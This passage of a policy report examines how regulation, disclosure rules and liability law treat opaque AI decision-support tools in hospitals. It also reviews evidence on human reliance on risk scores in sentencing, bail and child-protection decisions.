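The agency also withdrew its 2024 forecast that disclosure would save up to $3 billion over ten years by leading hospitals to choose more sensitive sepsis models. By the end of 2025 it had found no evidence of this. One year is a short time to judge a ten-year forecast, but the doubt is reasonable because many organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model eight months after the disclosure rule took effect.

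Pennic puts the savings from HTI-5 at $1.55 billion, which is the present value of about $108 million a year forever, discounted at 7% (108.1 / 0.07 ≈ 1,544). The figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the 60 certification requirements and revises seven others, so it does not measure the cost of AI disclosure alone.

A separate federal rule against discrimination requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use race, sex, age or similar characteristics, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. This duty continues after 28 December, but health-record companies will no longer have to give hospitals the information they need to carry it out.

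### What the European Union requires

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which is fully in force for new products, requires an independent body to assess any software that informs diagnosis or treatment before the maker can sell it. This applies even if a clinician can check the software's advice. The maker's instructions must state the software's purpose, performance and remaining risks.

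The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. An AI tool can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs independent assessment, as most medical software does, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires makers to give hospitals instructions that cover the tool's purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and how to interpret its output. It doesn't ban opaque models. Makers must describe features that help to explain the output only "where applicable", and performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". How much hospitals learn will depend on how regulators interpret those phrases.

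Article 14 requires makers to design a high-risk tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Makers must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. A separate article requires hospitals to assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Awareness of automation bias may not reduce it much, since the Pakistani physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still scored worse when a chatbot's advice contained errors.

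Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them and that they consider harmful. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include triaging emergency patients but not ordinary diagnostic software. A patient could therefore demand an explanation from an emergency department that used AI to decide who should be seen first, but not from a ward where AI missed their sepsis.

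European data protection law also gives people a right to information about decisions made solely by automated means. This right normally doesn't cover decision support, because a clinician is involved. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital that follows nearly all of a tool's alerts.

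The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 86 do not apply yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A tool already on the market by the relevant date falls under them only if its maker later changes its design significantly. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Articles 13 and 14 would not apply to them directly, so their manufacturers may never face these duties in their present form.

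### The United Kingdom

Britain has no separate law on medical AI, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates such software under general device rules. In 2024 it published advisory principles on transparency with its American and Canadian counterparts. The health service's safety standards in England go further by requiring the maker of a clinical IT system to document the hazards and the hospital to make its own safety assessment before using the system. Neither document has to report accuracy by patient group.

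### One sepsis alert under both sets of rules

Suppose a health-record company supplies a sepsis alert based on decision trees, and a hospital uses it on its wards. The table shows what each party should be told, assuming the maker follows the rules and the American version has FDA clearance.

| | United States, until 28 December 2026 | United States, afterwards | EU, now | EU, from August 2028 |
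|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | device instructions; access to the 31 facts | device instructions | purpose, performance and risks | also how to interpret the output and when to override it |
| Hospital | the same | device instructions, plus whatever its contract requires | the same | also accuracy measures, oversight arrangements and how to keep logs |
| Patient | nothing under these rules | nothing under these rules | nothing specific | nothing specific, unless the tool triages emergency patients |

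In practice an American hospital may get less than this. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the repeal, says that many decision-support tools inside the health record fall outside the FDA's device review. For those tools, the table's second column would lose the device instructions too, leaving only the hospital's contract.

Some American states protect patients more than federal law does. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 requires health providers to tell patients when AI is used in their care, though in an emergency they may do so afterwards. Patients learn from this that a tool was involved, but not how accurate it is.

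Even a detailed disclosure could omit how many of a tool's alerts are false, which is what a nurse would most like to know. A maker could meet a duty to report accuracy by giving an AUROC, but Epic's newer sepsis model had a high AUROC even though most of its alerts were false. That model also needed very different thresholds at different hospitals to catch the same share of cases, so a hospital has to get its own figures from local validation rather than from a general label.

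### What makers have published

Audits of public documents have found large gaps in what makers disclose. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues examined the FDA's summaries for 130 AI devices. For 126 devices, the maker had reported only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the study began. Ninety-three summaries did not report testing at more than one site, and only 17 mentioned considering performance in different demographic groups.

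A later audit, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024), covered 692 devices that the FDA had authorised up to 2023. It found that 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and that 81.6% didn't give their ages. Without the ages, a children's hospital can't tell whether a maker tested its tool on any children.

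Disclosure is no better in Europe. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of 100 AI radiology products on sale there. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr and colleagues (2024) scored the public documentation of 14 European radiology products against a detailed questionnaire. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%.

These audits measure only what makers publish, and a maker may have shown regulators confidential tests that it did not publish. That possibility is somewhat reassuring about safety, but a hospital cannot use unpublished tests to choose between two products.

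Documents written for customers can also be incomplete. Lu and colleagues (2022) compared the documentation for 12 of Epic's prediction models with the items that published reporting guidelines recommend. The documentation for the median model covered 39% of the applicable items. This was before HTI-1 took effect, so the figure is a rough baseline for what a record company discloses voluntarily. Outsiders can't easily check how much the rule improved on it, because makers had to show the 31 facts only to users of their software.

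### Does anyone read the documents?

ASTP/ONC's main argument for repeal was that nobody seemed to use the information. The agency knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened it. Health record companies had told the agency that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use it.

This is weak evidence that the documents went unread. The agency proposed the repeal less than a year after the requirement took effect, and HTI-1 didn't require anyone to track how many people read the documents. The health-record companies that reported a lack of interest were also paying to produce them. Their software could presumably have logged each time someone opened one, which would have been better evidence.

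Still, the claim about busy clinicians is probably right. Staff using TREWS rarely had time to explore the explanation on the alert page itself, so they were unlikely to follow a link to a technical document. Some of them did want to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled their own, and the 31 facts could answer that kind of question. A department head could look up the answer once and tell the rest of the staff.

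Most of the public comments on HTI-5 opposed removing the facts, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that the real readers were the hospital teams responsible for buying tools and keeping them safe. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) supports this indirectly. It found from a 2023 survey that 61% of the hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Many hospitals therefore had staff who could use such documents, though the survey can't show that they read them.

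Reading about a tool may not help a clinician use it well. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment studied the software's performance before they started, but still gained nothing on average from its predictions. Documents seem more likely to help before a hospital buys a tool. Epic defined sepsis for its first model by billing codes alone, and a hospital that knew this would have had good reason to test the model before switching on the alerts.

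Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 facts in their purchase contracts and again with every model update. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a small hospital that already depends on one company for its patient records has much less bargaining power.

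## Who is responsible when advice is wrong?

Disclosing a tool's error rates also affects who is blamed after an injury. A doctor can cite them to justify overruling the tool, while a hospital that knew them may struggle to explain why it kept using a poor tool. Most of the responsibility still falls on the clinician who followed or ignored the advice, although a new European directive will make it easier for patients to claim compensation from the tools' makers.

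### Four cases in negligence law

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence must generally show that the doctor's care fell below that of a competent doctor in the same specialty, and that this caused an injury. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, applied this test to a tool that recommends the dose of a cancer drug. The three law professors reasoned from general principles because courts had decided almost no cases about medical AI.

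Suppose the standard dose is 15 mg per kilogram every three weeks. The tool may recommend that dose or a different one, and either recommendation could be wrong for a particular patient. The table shows the likely result under current law.

| What the doctor does | Tool recommends standard care | Tool recommends something else |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | no injury, no claim | no injury, no claim |
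| Follows wrong advice | injury, probably not negligent | injury, probably negligent |
| Rejects right advice | injury, probably negligent | injury, probably not negligent |
| Rejects wrong advice | no injury, no claim | no injury, no claim |

If a patient is injured, the doctor's liability depends on whether they gave standard care, regardless of what the tool advised. Doctors can therefore avoid liability by following the tool only when it agrees with usual practice. MedTech Dive reports that the three professors worried doctors would use AI merely to confirm their decisions, and patients would lose the benefit of any tool that was better than standard care.

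The right-hand column would change if using AI became part of standard care. A doctor who followed unusual advice that proved wrong would have a defence, and one who rejected unusual advice that proved right could be negligent. According to HealthExec, the three professors expected doctors to gain the defence well before they faced the new liability. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that doctors could eventually also be negligent for not consulting a tool at all. Gerke told Medical Economics in October 2025 that AI wasn't yet part of the standard of care but might be soon.

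The table fits treatment better than diagnosis. When a radiologist misses a bleed in the brain, there is no standard dose to compare with, and the court has to decide whether a competent radiologist would have seen it. If software had flagged the scan, the patient's lawyer can also argue that the radiologist was warned.

Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The article advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason other than that the system produced it. An emergency doctor can do this for a sepsis alert by noting what the examination found. Giving such a reason is much harder when the tool provides only a score and the clinician has nothing else to check.

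### How mock jurors judge a treatment decision

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether ordinary Americans judge doctors as the table predicts. The study recruited about 2,000 adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Most of those excluded had failed comprehension checks. Each participant read one version of the cancer-drug case, in which the tool recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment always harmed the patient, so the advice was wrong whenever the doctor accepted it and right whenever the doctor rejected it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

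*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with American and German adults and with 248 German physicians. The study included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion often decides the case. Higher ratings in the study mean less blame.

| Treatment given | Tool's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
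|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Nonstandard | followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Standard | rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In the 2020 experiment, following the tool raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever treatment the doctor gave, and giving standard care raised it by 0.68 points whether or not the doctor followed the tool. The jurors therefore gave more weight to the tool than to standard care, the opposite of what legal doctrine suggests. Tobia and colleagues conclude that negligence law is unlikely to discourage doctors from following unusual advice and may encourage it.

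The later American results follow the same order, but the effects are much smaller. Following the tool had an effect of 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier figure, and standard care had an effect of 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues present this as a successful replication. The pattern did replicate, but that description omits how much the effect shrank. Public attitudes may have changed in three years, or the slightly different wording and samples may have mattered.

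Neither experiment shows that the doctrine is wrong. Participants heard no expert witnesses, did not discuss the case with other jurors, and rated reasonableness instead of reaching a verdict. In a real trial, an expert would probably tell the jury that five times the usual dose was far outside normal practice. Most claims settle before trial, though both sides negotiate with a jury's likely view in mind.

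### Radiologists who miss what the software found

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 people to read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and to decide whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Some participants read that AI had also missed the abnormality, others read that AI had flagged it, and a control group read nothing about AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient.

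| What participants read about AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Nearly three-quarters of participants sided against a radiologist who overruled the software's correct flag of a brain bleed, while half sided against one who missed the same bleed when the software missed it too. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that people may treat AI as magic and assume it gets everything right.

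Error rates helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case, which makes sense. Ignoring a flag is less careless than it sounds if half of all flags are false. And if software that is almost never wrong when it calls a scan clear also missed the bleed, the bleed was probably hard to see. The effect was smaller for lung cancer, where the drop from 78.7% to 73.1% could easily be chance, with about 136 people in each group.

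The same team then tested whether the radiologist's routine matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who overruled software that had correctly flagged a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the software and then with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did. The difference is about 22 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 11 to 33.

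The radiologist who did two readings looked twice and also formed an opinion before seeing the flag, so the experiment can't show which of these influenced the jurors. It also measured only blame, and in earlier experiments with clinicians, deciding before seeing the advice made no clear difference to accuracy. A hospital that required two readings could spend a lot of radiologists' time on legal protection without making patients any safer.

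### Why blame may push clinicians to defer

A clinician who rightly rejects bad advice gets no legal credit for it, because the patient isn't harmed and has no reason to sue. Suppose software flags 100 scans on which a radiologist sees nothing, and 10 of those patients really have a bleed. If the radiologist overrules every flag, each of the 10 missed bleeds could lead to a lawsuit, with the software's warning on record. If the radiologist orders another test for everyone, 90 patients have a test they didn't need, but few of them will sue.

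Further tests may be the right choice in that example, since a missed bleed can kill. But the radiologist's legal incentive would be much the same if only one flag in 1,000 were correct. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird says that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are too severe for radiologists, and that patients face anxiety and extra tests as a result.

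Some doctors expect to take the blame. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians discussing AI in psychiatry worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a tool. One said that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, "it's still the psychiatrist's fault". But according to the review *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, German studies suggest that other physicians expect AI to lower their risk of being sued. Only three of the studies in that review (3%) mentioned malpractice.

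The experiments on blame studied jurors, so they can't show whether fear of blame changes how clinicians use advice. The incentive to defer exists in theory, but its strength in a working hospital is unknown.

### Makers' liability in Europe

Under product liability, a patient can claim compensation from a maker without proving that anyone was careless, but has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software.

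Several of its rules are directly relevant to opaque tools. Once a patient has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, and to present it in a form that is easy to understand, though the court must protect trade secrets. If the maker fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

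The court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the injury, if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker can try to rebut either presumption. Secrecy and complexity have usually protected makers by making faults hard to prove, but under these rules both can count against them.

A wrong output doesn't necessarily make a product defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its instructions and labelling when they decide this. The maker of a sepsis alert that catches 82% of cases could argue that everyone knew it would miss some. The patient could answer that courts must also consider whether a product designed to prevent harm failed to do so. Courts will have to settle how far a published error rate protects the maker.

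The directive also prevents makers from reducing what they owe a patient by pointing to a doctor's mistake. If defective software and a careless radiologist both miss a blood clot, the patient can claim the full amount from the maker, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. The patient can still sue the doctor for negligence.

Hospitals can also become liable as manufacturers. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. A hospital that retrained a model on its own patients' data without the manufacturer's consent might fall under this rule. This gives hospitals a reason to avoid local retraining, even though it can make a model more accurate.

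The rules will differ between countries at first, because each must write the directive into its own law. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers who write for companies defending such claims, found in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Finland and Sweden proposed to drop the word "excessive" from the rule on technical difficulty, which would make the rule easier for patients to use. Makers can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but Finland will not allow that defence.

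The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people prove negligence, but later withdrew it. In October 2026, the European Parliament's centrist parties were divided over whether to revive such rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The American position and contracts

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. In many states, a patient who blames a product's design must show that a safer design was feasible, which is difficult without access to the model. Makers can also argue that they only had to warn the doctor, who was then responsible for protecting the patient. Federal law blocks many claims about devices that went through the FDA's strictest review. But most AI devices reached the market by an easier route,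 in which the maker shows that the device is similar to an older product, and that route gives makers much less protection.

Contracts can shift liability from the maker to the hospital. In 2009, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described how American makers of health-record software used "hold harmless" clauses, in which customers agreed not to hold the makers liable for injuries even when the software was at fault. The makers reasoned that clinicians, as trained professionals, should notice errors. That argument is weaker for an opaque model, because the clinician can't inspect the calculation and may have no other way to recognise a mistake.

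European makers can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured patient. But the directive doesn't stop a maker and a hospital from agreeing which of them bears the final cost, so a hospital with little bargaining power may still end up paying.

### A maker that accepted liability

IDx-DR, a test for diabetic eye disease, is the best-known exception. It worked without a specialist in a trial of 900 people with diabetes, and the FDA authorised it in April 2018. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to a specialist or another test in a year. The company's founder, the eye specialist Michael Abràmoff, said the company would accept liability for the software's output when staff used the test as directed, and that it carried malpractice insurance.

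This is a reasonable division of responsibility because a family doctor who can't interpret a retinal photograph can't catch the software's mistakes. The clinic remains responsible for what it controls, such as taking the photographs properly and arranging the referral. The promise also gives the company a financial reason to keep the test accurate.

The maker of a sepsis alert would find it harder to make the same promise. IDx-DR looks for one disease under fixed conditions, so an insurer can estimate how many mistakes it will make. At the sensitivity measured in its trial, it would miss about 13 of every 100 patients with the disease. The outcome of a sepsis alert also depends on the hospital's threshold and how quickly staff respond, and the maker controls neither.

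### Does the clinician absorb blame for the system?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in which the public blamed the nearest person for the failure of a complex automated system. The cases include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (reproduced by EPIC).

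The software's maker chooses the training data, the hospital sets the alert threshold and the workload, and the clinician may have a few seconds to judge a score that nobody can explain. If hospital policy says that clinicians make every final decision, the clinician is answerable for errors that came mostly from other people's choices. The software's record then looks better because staff and investigators classify its failures as human error.

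The usual reply is that a patient needs one identifiable person who is responsible for their care and can explain a decision and put it right. A company that has never met the patient can't do that. Doctors also often have options that the Air France pilots lacked, such as examining the patient again or asking a colleague. If clinicians were excused for following wrong recommendations, they would have less reason to check them.

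The reply is a good argument for making clinicians answerable to the patient, but not for making them bear all the blame or cost. Responsibility should depend on how much control each party had. An emergency doctor who ignores a sepsis alert without looking at the patient deserves more blame than a radiologist who accepts a false all-clear at the end of a list that has doubled in length. Whoever set the radiologist's workload bears much of the fault. The European rule on shared fault is a partial remedy, because it lets the patient recover damages from the tool's maker even when a doctor was also careless.

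### What hospitals can do

Hospitals make decisions that individual clinicians don't, such as which tools to buy and when to stop using them. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals, issued guidance on using AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists governance, continuing quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety events among the guidance's seven elements. The guidance also calls for policies on local validation, according to 24x7. The two organisations plan a voluntary certification programme.

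Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance isn't binding. It may still affect liability, because if most hospitals adopt the practices it recommends, a patient's lawyer could argue that a hospital without them fell below the normal standard.

A formal governance team can approve each tool before staff use it. The team needs both clinicians who know the work and people who can read a validation study, and it should record each tool's purpose and who is responsible for it. The hospital can then run the tool on its own patients without showing clinicians the output, as Duke did with Sepsis Watch, and choose a threshold that produces a manageable number of alerts. It should repeat the test after major updates.

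Many hospitals use predictive models that they have not tested on their own data. The survey by Nong and colleagues implies that about 40% of all American hospitals had a model whose accuracy they had checked this way, and 25% had one they had not checked. Most hospitals that used models got them from their health-record company, and those that built their own were more likely to test them. Hospitals reported their own practices, and the survey didn't establish how good their tests were.

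Monitoring after launch is harder for small hospitals. Suppose 20% of a tool's alerts are correct at first, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%, using the usual 5% significance level. It would need to check roughly

2.8² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 500 alerts

A hospital with 1,000 alerts a month can do this in about two weeks, while one with 50 a month would need ten months. Checking alerts doesn't show which patients the tool missed, so someone also has to review the records of patients who never triggered an alert.

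Incident reports can reveal problems sooner than monthly figures, particularly if hospitals share them. A nurse may notice that a tool keeps missing one kind of patient long before the figures change. But staff tend to record an injury as a clinician's error unless the form has a field for whether software gave advice and what it recommended. Without that field, the hospital's records would create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a person is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

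Someone also needs the authority to switch a tool off before its maker agrees, and a plan for working once it is off. Without that plan, a hospital that relies on a tool's alerts, as some did with Epic's first sepsis model, can learn that the tool is performing badly but have no safe way to stop using it.

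## Which lessons carry over to other high-stakes decisions?

Like clinicians, judges and child-protection workers receive risk scores but make the final decision. Child-protection workers have used unexplained scores with good results, while judges have often ignored a simple checklist that they could read for themselves. Outside medicine, a score's opacity therefore seems to matter less than whether staff learn how their decisions turned out and whether they have information that the tool lacks.

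### Virginia's sentencing checklist

In July 2002, courts across Virginia began using a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies. The state wanted to keep the quarter of them least likely to reoffend out of jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes the score as a sum of points for factors such as age, employment and past convictions. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the checklist, and a box on the cover sheet tells the judge whether the score is low enough for a lighter sentence. Judges can turn the page to see the points.

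The score influenced judges. Offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of the people recommended for a lighter sentence got one. Overall incarceration of these offenders stayed the same, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges seemed to use the score less over time.

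Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so they score higher on the checklist, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants'. It actually rose by 4 points. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in the published version, add that full compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

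Findings about appropriate reliance carry over only where the tool and its user have the same aim. A researcher studying sepsis alerts can count a missed case as an error, because everyone agrees that the aim is to find sepsis. A judge, however, also has to decide how much punishment someone deserves, and may correctly predict that a teenager will reoffend but still choose leniency.

Virginia's checklist is typical of court tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine* that machine learning is rare in this field and that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. The maker of COMPAS, the best-known American tool, discloses little about it, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a simple weighted sum. Courts therefore offer very little evidence about models too complex to read, though they offer plenty about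 secret formulas.

### Outcomes that a judge never sees

A bail judge learns the outcomes only for the defendants they release. If the judge demands cash bail, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved if released without it, just as nobody learns what an untransferred embryo would have become.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, partly solved this problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge saw a score based on age and criminal history for some defendants, chosen at random, and not for others. The judge can make two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who goes on to offend, or demanding bail from someone who wouldn't have. The second kind can't be counted directly, but it equals all the harmless defendants minus the harmless ones released. Random assignment makes the total number of harmless defendants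 about the same in two groups of equal size, so it cancels out:

change in mistakes = (R₁ − H₁) − (R₀ − H₀)

R is the number of released people who offend, and H is the number of released people who don't. The label 1 means with the score, and 0 means without it. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge releases 100 who offend and 600 who don't. With the score, the judge releases 105 who offend and 640 who don't. The change is (105 − 640) − (100 − 600) = −35, so the judge makes 35 fewer mistakes with the score, regardless of how many of the defendants were harmless.

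In the real trial, the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in about 70% of cases without the score and 75% with it, but the rate of mistakes didn't change significantly. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mostly by recommending bail for people who would have caused no trouble. These interim results come from one county. The method helps researchers, but judges still can't learn from experience which of their bail decisions were needless.

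### Child-protection staff who saw wrong scores

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have had a tool that condenses hundreds of facts from public records into a score from 1 to 20, without explaining the score. Because of a fault, the software miscalculated some of its inputs, and staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study how staff respond to bad advice in real cases.

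The tool marked the highest-risk cases for investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. They investigated 66% of the marked cases, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Even when a high-risk case's score was more than 12 points too low, they were as likely to investigate it as if the tool had marked it.

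Staff could have done this without realising that the score was wrong. They had heard the call and could open the family's records, so they had their own reasons to worry about a child. De-Arteaga and colleagues credit that access, the time to use it, and staff having learned the job before the tool arrived. New staff might do less well. The protection was also incomplete. The 57% is still well above the 45% of all cases that staff investigated, although some of the wrongly marked families may have needed a visit anyway.

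### Two trials with better results

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool, with 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate, and could see the tool's score for a random set of them. The teams knew what kinds of records the tool used but got no explanation of any score. Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families than before.

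Hospital records cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families, so this trial does not have the missing outcomes that affect studies of bail. Its main result, a combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit, is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how they would combine them.

A second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who had the score arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Fewer reports is weaker evidence than fewer injuries, because people may stop reporting a family once the child has left home.

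These results are better than most of those from hospitals, where more accurate software did not improve the average radiologist's performance in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that the radiologists and their software read the same X-ray, whereas the Colorado social workers knew the current allegation in detail and their tool only summarised the family's history. Their notes suggest that the score led them to discuss what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills also estimated that decisions made by the tool alone would have been no better than those of the teams who used it, even on assumptions that favoured the tool. But neither trial varied how much the staff knew, so the explanation that their extra information made the difference remains untested.

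### Why rules requiring human oversight often fail

Many governments allow officials to use algorithms only if a person oversees each decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress the official's discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output. Judges have often used their discretion to detain people whom the tool would release. Officials given explanations and training still follow wrong advice, as clinicians do.

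Green also objects that these rules make bad tools look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score can't improve sentences without changing some of them. Green also found little good evidence that judges give scores the right weight. With such evidence, the court could reasonably answer that a score is one factor among many, as a blood test is for a doctor.

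Oversight rules can also move blame onto front-line staff, as Elish warned. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Fear of blame may lead officials to follow a tool's recommendation even when they learn nothing from it. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions that judges made with and without recommendations. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame if the defendant then reoffended. Mock jurors likewise blamed doctors less for following a tool.

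Green proposes that an agency publish evidence that a tool suits the decision, and that staff can oversee it, before the public or an elected body approves its use. The child-protection trials measured what staff and tool achieved together and found a benefit, so they support this proposal better than they support Green's pessimism about oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is weaker than Green's proposal. None of the policies Green reviewed, including the draft Act, required a test of whether people could oversee the tool.

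### Which conditions hold where

Each of the main clinical findings depends on a condition that other fields may lack. Clinicians learned from using TREWS because they saw how patients fared. Experienced mammogram readers resisted wrong suggestions better than novices did, but resisting them takes independent expertise and time to apply it. Duke's silent test of Sepsis Watch was useful because staff later received the same tool. Negligence law can assign blame fairly only if someone can trace who decided what, and on what advice.

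| Condition | Medicine | Criminal justice | Child welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes come back | Often for diagnoses, seldom for rejected embryos | Only for people released | Mainly for families investigated |
| Staff have independent expertise and time | At the bedside, less so for forecasts | Partly; reoffending is hard for anyone to predict | Yes, where staff know the allegation and can open the records |
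| The product is stable | Often not; makers and hospitals retune it | Mostly; Virginia kept its checklist until 2013 | Mostly, apart from Allegheny's software fault |
| The decision is traceable | Partly; records may omit the tool's advice | Partly; a judge signs, but others shape the sentence | Partly; teams keep notes but decide together |

Court decisions seem easier to trace than they are. Virginia's sentencing commission holds a record of every felony sentence, but close to nine in ten convictions came from guilty pleas, where the prosecutor often negotiated the sentence that the judge approved. Judges could also ignore a recommendation for a lighter sentence without giving a written reason, as long as they stayed within the ordinary guidelines.

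### Approving advanced AI like a drug or device

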